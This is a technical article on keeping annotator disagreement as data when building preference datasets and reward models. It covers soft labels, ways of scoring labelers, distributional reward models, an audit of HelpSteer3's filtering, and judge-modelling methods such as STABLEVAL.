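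A follow-up on software tasks, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), found that much of the model's apparent lead over people on divided items comes from an unfair comparison. The model is scored against a combined label, in which individual errors partly cancel, while people are scored against other individuals. In one dataset, six volunteers rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for changes to their code. On the half of the notes that divided them most, chance-corrected agreement was 0.40 among the volunteers and 0.63 between GPT-4 and their median rating. Comparing each volunteer with the median of the other five raised the volunteers' agreement to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was small enough to be due to chance.

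Choosing items because people disagreed on them also lowers the human score automatically. To measure this effect on summaries of computer code, He and colleagues put one of three human raters in the AI judge's place and kept only the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater's score exceeded the agreement between the other two by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30, so it was not a sign of superhuman judgment. Over all items, three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) also scored below the human baseline on every criterion.

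The same selection effect makes people look too good on unanimous items. Their agreement there is 100% because any disagreement would have removed the item from the set. In the MT-Bench results that Elangovan and colleagues list for three pairs of models, GPT-4 gave the same answer as the humans on 40 of 51 unanimous comparisons, or 78%. If any two people agree on 73% of comparisons, a fourth person would match a unanimous group of three only 83% of the time if errors are independent, or 89% if the disagreements are coin flips. Compared with that person, GPT-4 falls short by 5 to 11 points instead of 22, and with 51 comparisons the difference could be chance.

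A team can check an AI judge against its own gold set without either distortion if four researchers label the set. The team scores one researcher and the AI judge against the majority label of the other three, then repeats this for each researcher. If the AI judge scores as well as the researchers, it predicts the team's preferences about as well as another member would. To learn whether it also predicts users' preferences, the team would have to repeat the test with users.

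## Keeping disagreement as data

A vote or a discussion usually ends with one winner per comparison, and the team discards the losing votes, though it could keep them. Suppose ten researchers judge the two flea summaries. Seven choose B because A gets Comfortis wrong, and three choose A because B never mentions harm to the dogs. A majority label records only "B", while a soft label records the split, 70% for B and 30% for A.

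*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats a soft label as an estimate of the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. A team can calculate it by averaging the votes, and can still recover the majority's choice by checking which response got more than half. The team can't recover the soft label from the majority's choice alone, because a vote of ten to none and a vote of six to four produce the same majority label.

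### Scoring a labeler against a split vote

There are at least three ways to score a labeler on the flea comparison. The simplest counts an answer as right if it matches the majority, so B earns 1 point and A earns 0.

Another way is to score the labeler by the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen researcher, which is 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. A key written by a single researcher gives the same score on average but depends more on luck, since that researcher might be one of the three who chose A.

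The team can also ask the labeler how likely a researcher is to choose B, and compare the answer with a randomly chosen researcher's vote, counted as 1 for B and 0 for A:

score = 1 − (researcher's vote − stated probability)²

A labeler who says 70% scores 0.91 if the researcher chose B and 0.51 if the researcher chose A. The average over all ten researchers is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79, and no other answer does better:

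| Stated probability of B | Match with majority | Match with a random researcher | Score for the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squaring removes the incentive to exaggerate. If labelers earned the probability they gave to the researcher's choice, a labeler who was 70% sure would earn 0.58 on average by answering 70% and 0.70 by answering 100%.

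The three methods can pass different people. For example, a test might have 50 comparisons and a pass mark of 39 points. The ten researchers are unanimous on 30 comparisons and split seven to three on the other 20. Dana and Fay each miss 6 of the unanimous comparisons and side with the majority on all 20 split ones. Eli gets every unanimous comparison right but sides with the minority on 12 of the split ones. Dana and Eli are certain of every answer. Fay is certain on the unanimous comparisons but states a probability of 70% on the split ones.

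| Labeler | Match with majority | Match with a random researcher | Score for the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 44, pass | 38, fail | 38, fail |
| Eli | 38, fail | 39.2, pass | 39.2, pass |
| Fay | 44, pass | 38, fail | 39.8, pass |

Scoring against the majority gives Eli the same penalty for siding with three researchers as it gives Dana for missing something all ten saw. With a random researcher as the standard, siding with the minority lowers the score by 0.4 points instead of 1. Fay made the same choices as Dana but passes the last test because Fay knew which comparisons would divide the researchers. A team that considers six clear misses too many could set a separate minimum score for the unanimous comparisons.

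Asking for a probability tests how well labelers predict the researchers' labels, so a team that wants labelers' own preferences has to ask for those separately.

### Training on proportions or weights

The usual penalty for a reward model depends only on which response won. To fit the proportion instead, the team counts both responses, each according to its share of the votes:

penalty = −s × log p − (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

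Here s is the share of judges who chose B, and p = σ(score of B − score of A) is the model's predicted probability that a person prefers B. When s is 0.7, the penalty is smallest at p = 0.7, which corresponds to B scoring 0.85 points above A. If the gap grows to 3 points, the penalty rises from 0.61 to 0.95. With the majority label "B", the same change would lower the penalty from 0.36 to 0.05, so training would keep widening the gap. (Using each of the ten votes as a separate training example has the same effect as the soft label, since seven examples pull one way and three pull the other.)

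A team can also keep the majority's winner but give less weight to pairs on which annotators disagreed. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites a 2012 project that penalized errors more heavily on items where annotators were unanimous. For preferences, one possible weight is the margin of victory. The flea pair would then have a weight of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1 for a unanimous pair and 0 for a tied pair.

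When the model scores both summaries equally, this weight and the soft label have the same effect on the gap between the scores. The soft label stops widening the gap once it reaches 0.85, but the weighted majority label keeps widening it. Weighting therefore makes overconfidence on divided pairs grow more slowly but doesn't prevent it.

Soft labels also have a limitation. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that an ordinary reward model can express disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. The gap is zero if half the judges love response A and hate response B while the other half feel the opposite, and also if nobody can tell the responses apart. This may be why, in the study of diverging preferences, training on every annotator's vote didn't help reward models identify pairs that divided annotators.

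### Predicting a range of rewards

A reward model can show the difference if it predicts a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, propose two versions. In one, the model predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. In the other, it predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each response, and the probability that a person prefers B is

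Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. Suppose B's average is one point higher than A's. If both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer B. If both are 1.35, it predicts 70%.

However, comparisons alone can't determine the scale, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second, its average must be 1 and its spread about 1. The method improved reward models on four datasets with divided preferences, but the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so those labels don't measure how people differ.

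Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their approach on Anthropic's data, in which some crowdworkers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained models on both kinds of comparison without marking which was which, and measured how much of the variation in predicted scores came from differences between responses rather than from the predicted spread. For the version that predicted averages and spreads, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. It was only 53% on the mixture, which showed that the labels followed two standards.

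They then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The version that predicts a probability for each score did so 32% of the time when they compared average scores, but 13% of the time when they compared scores near the bottom of each response's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Predicting a range made the model safer only when they used the range to avoid responses that do badly by either standard.

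The method did less well on real disagreement between annotators. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the same penalty on MultiPref, it matched annotators' preferences only 53% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary reward model. A revised version that also learned from ties and preference strength reached 66% and was better at finding pairs that divided annotators.

None of these methods recovers how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The low-income minority badly needs that information. A soft label would record the size of the minority but not how much it loses. They prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone.

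### An early test of divided training data

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether pairs that annotators disagree on are useful for training. They used the Reddit summary comparisons, some of which had many votes. Annotators split 11 to 11 on a pair about a road trip and voted 22 to 0 on another about dating a married man.

From the pairs with more than one vote, they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set with a spread of agreement gave the highest accuracy, and the low-agreement set gave the lowest. The same two sets gave the best and worst results when they used the reward models to train a small summarizer and scored its output by overlap with reference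 summaries.

The team also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The rank correlation for relevance was higher with the mixed set (0.74) than with the high-agreement set (0.51), but for consistency with the article it was lower (0.35 against 0.75). Gooding and Mansoor suggest that the two texts in a high-agreement pair differ in obvious ways, and that a reward model may learn superficial lessons from such pairs.

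These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the summaries came from models built by 2020. The test comparisons were also a random sample, so the mixed set probably resembled them more than the high- or low-agreement sets did. The experiment is evidence against dropping all divided pairs, but it didn't test soft labels, because every training pair had a single winner. On a pair like the road trip, that winner was arbitrary, and a soft label of 50% would have been accurate.

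### Do strong preferences predict another person's choice?

If annotators say how strongly they prefer a response, a team might be able to predict agreement without collecting many votes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia. Its annotators rated each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

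The researchers set aside one annotator's vote at a time. If the remaining annotators all favored the same response, the researchers averaged the strength of those votes and checked whether the held-out annotator agreed.

| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

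Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strong preferences predict more reproducible choices, and caution that the figures apply only when the other annotators agree. But Nvidia's data preparation guarantees the two perfect scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the team collected at least three votes per pair, kept the three closest together, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Two votes for different responses can be that close only if they are −1 and 1. A dissenting vote could therefore remain in the data only if the other two annotators both rated the difference as slight, which makes their average strength exactly 1. Whenever the average was higher, the third vote had to agree.

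The audit's counts fit this explanation. When a pair's three votes are unanimous, all three qualify as held-out votes, but when they split two to one, only the dissenter's does. If 118 of the 2,467 pairs were split, there would be exactly 7,165 qualifying votes, and the table's first row also shows 118 disagreements.

The audit therefore can't show whether strong preferences predict agreement. A proper test would need the votes from before filtering. MultiPref kept all its votes, and its annotators sometimes had strong preferences in opposite directions, so one annotator's strong preference doesn't guarantee that another annotator will agree.

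### Modeling the judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on language tasks and sorts the methods for learning from individual votes into three families. The first assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how reliably each annotator finds it, as the Dawid-Skene method does. The second trains a shared model with a separate output for each annotator. The third represents each annotator by a list of numbers learned from that person's choices, which works even with thousands of annotators who each labeled only a few items.

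According to Xu and Jurgens, the field has moved from predicting one consensus label toward predicting the labels of individuals, then of groups, and recently the whole split of opinion, though few methods predict that split. They find that the most successful methods use partial pooling, in which the estimate for each person also uses everyone else's data. Suppose an annotator chose the longer response in 9 of 10 comparisons, while annotators overall do so 55% of the time. If the model treats the overall rate as 20 more comparisons, 11 of them won by the longer response, it estimates this person's rate at (9 + 11) / 30, or 67%. With more data from that annotator, the estimate would depend less on the others.

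*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI systems using a method from the first family. It estimates judges' reliability much as Dawid-Skene does but doesn't round the result to a single label. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cara, Ana had a 68% chance of being right when the other two disagreed with her. STABLEVAL would give the response she chose a credit of 0.68, rather than the full credit Dawid-Skene would give it.

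They tested whether this makes rankings more stable by repeatedly recalculating them with only some of the annotators. The figures show how far a system's rank typically moved, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
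| ConvAbuse, abusive conversations | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS, accuracy of summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STABLEVAL did best on MT-Bench, where judges disagreed most, and worst on MSLR, which had only 78 annotations. Bonagiri and colleagues report a small improvement on MT-Bench without a margin of error, and it didn't change any system's rank when they used all the annotators. They also converted MT-Bench's comparisons into a grade for each response, so a response that beat a weak opponent and lost to a strong one received conflicting grades even if no two judges disagreed.

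In simulations with known answers, STABLEVAL's scores were less accurate than a majority vote's when each item had three labels, but more accurate when each had five. Dawid-Skene was more accurate than both and produced rankings as stable as STABLEVAL's. Most of the benefit in these simulations seems to come from estimating judges' reliability, and little from keeping the probabilities.

STABLEVAL's probabilities estimate which answer is right, so they also differ from soft labels, which describe how people chose. If ten researchers are each 84% accurate and make independent errors, a vote of seven to three makes the majority's answer about 99.9% likely to be right, but the soft label would still be 70%. A method that assumes one true answer will treat people with a consistent minority view as unreliable, and Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

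### Objections and replies

One objection is that a model must still give one response, however carefully the team records the votes. Even with soft labels, training can produce a model that almost always gives the majority's response. During reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β usually keeps the model close to its original behavior. If A and B start out equally likely, full optimization makes the odds of B over A equal to e^(score gap / β). The seven-to-three vote gives a score gap of 0.85, so the odds are 7 to 3 if β is 1, but about 4,800 to 1 if β is 0.1.

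But the split can show that a third response would be better. For an ambiguous prompt, a model could ask what the user meant or answer both readings. An AI judge may favor one of these strategies, so how the team evaluates the model matters. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses covering several readings and 6.9 to those asking for clarification. When no third response is possible, a soft label mainly affects how strongly training favors the winner.

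Careless mistakes can also look like real differences of opinion. Kraus and Kroll object to keeping every label because some labels will always be mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate applied to a choice between two responses, and everyone had the same preference, each person would pick the response they didn't prefer about 15% of the time, and votes would split 85 to 15 on average.

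Relabeling after a delay can separate slips from lasting differences here too. If everyone really prefers B but slips 30% of the time, there is less than a 3% chance that all three researchers who chose A would choose it again. Relabeling takes extra time, so it suits a small gold set better than a large training set.

Kraus and Kroll would also treat disagreement differently depending on the task. If people disagree about how often a name appears in a document, someone has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, their answers may reflect different experiences and beliefs, which are worth recording. The flea comparison involves both kinds of disagreement, so the team could first correct anyone who misread what the post says about Comfortis and then record how people weigh the remaining faults.

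Three votes are also a poor estimate of a population's preferences. If 70% of people prefer B, three randomly chosen people will be unanimous for B 34% of the time, and a majority will choose A 22% of the time. Even a vote of seven to three is compatible with about 35% to 93% support in the population. To estimate the share within 10 points, a team would need about 80 people per comparison, drawn from the population it cares about.

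This matters less for training, because errors average out over many similar comparisons. If 70% of people prefer responses like B, a reward model can learn that proportion from enough single votes. Majority votes would exaggerate the consensus, with B winning 78% of the time with three voters per comparison and 84% with five. For training, a team may do better to spread its votes over many comparisons and keep every vote. It needs several votes on the same comparison when it wants to study that comparison or use it to test a labeler.

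Finally, some questions should be settled by policy or fact. If three in ten researchers think a chatbot should help with a dangerous request, the company may still want it to refuse every time. If three in ten believe that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, the date is still wrong. In these cases the team can use a single gold label for training and testing and keep the votes separately. Votes on the dangerous request would show how many labelers are likely to need the policy explained, and votes on the date would show how often people fail to check.

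### What a team has to store

For all of these methods, the team has to store each judge's own choice as well as the final label for each comparison, including ties and the strength of the preference if it asked for them. It also needs to save these votes before any filtering, since Nvidia's team removed the HelpSteer3 votes needed to test the value of strong preferences.

Each vote also needs a code that identifies the judge. Without it, nobody can estimate a judge's reliability, compare someone's first and second answers, or notice that the same three researchers dissent every time. None of this requires names. Recording age, ethnicity or politics would allow comparisons between groups, but Xu and Jurgens warn that it also creates privacy risks and that models may turn sparse data about a group into stereotypes.

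Finally, storing a reason for each choice lets the team check later whether a dissenting vote was a slip. HelpSteer3's annotators wrote 10 to 50 words for every vote, which is short enough to be practical on a large project.
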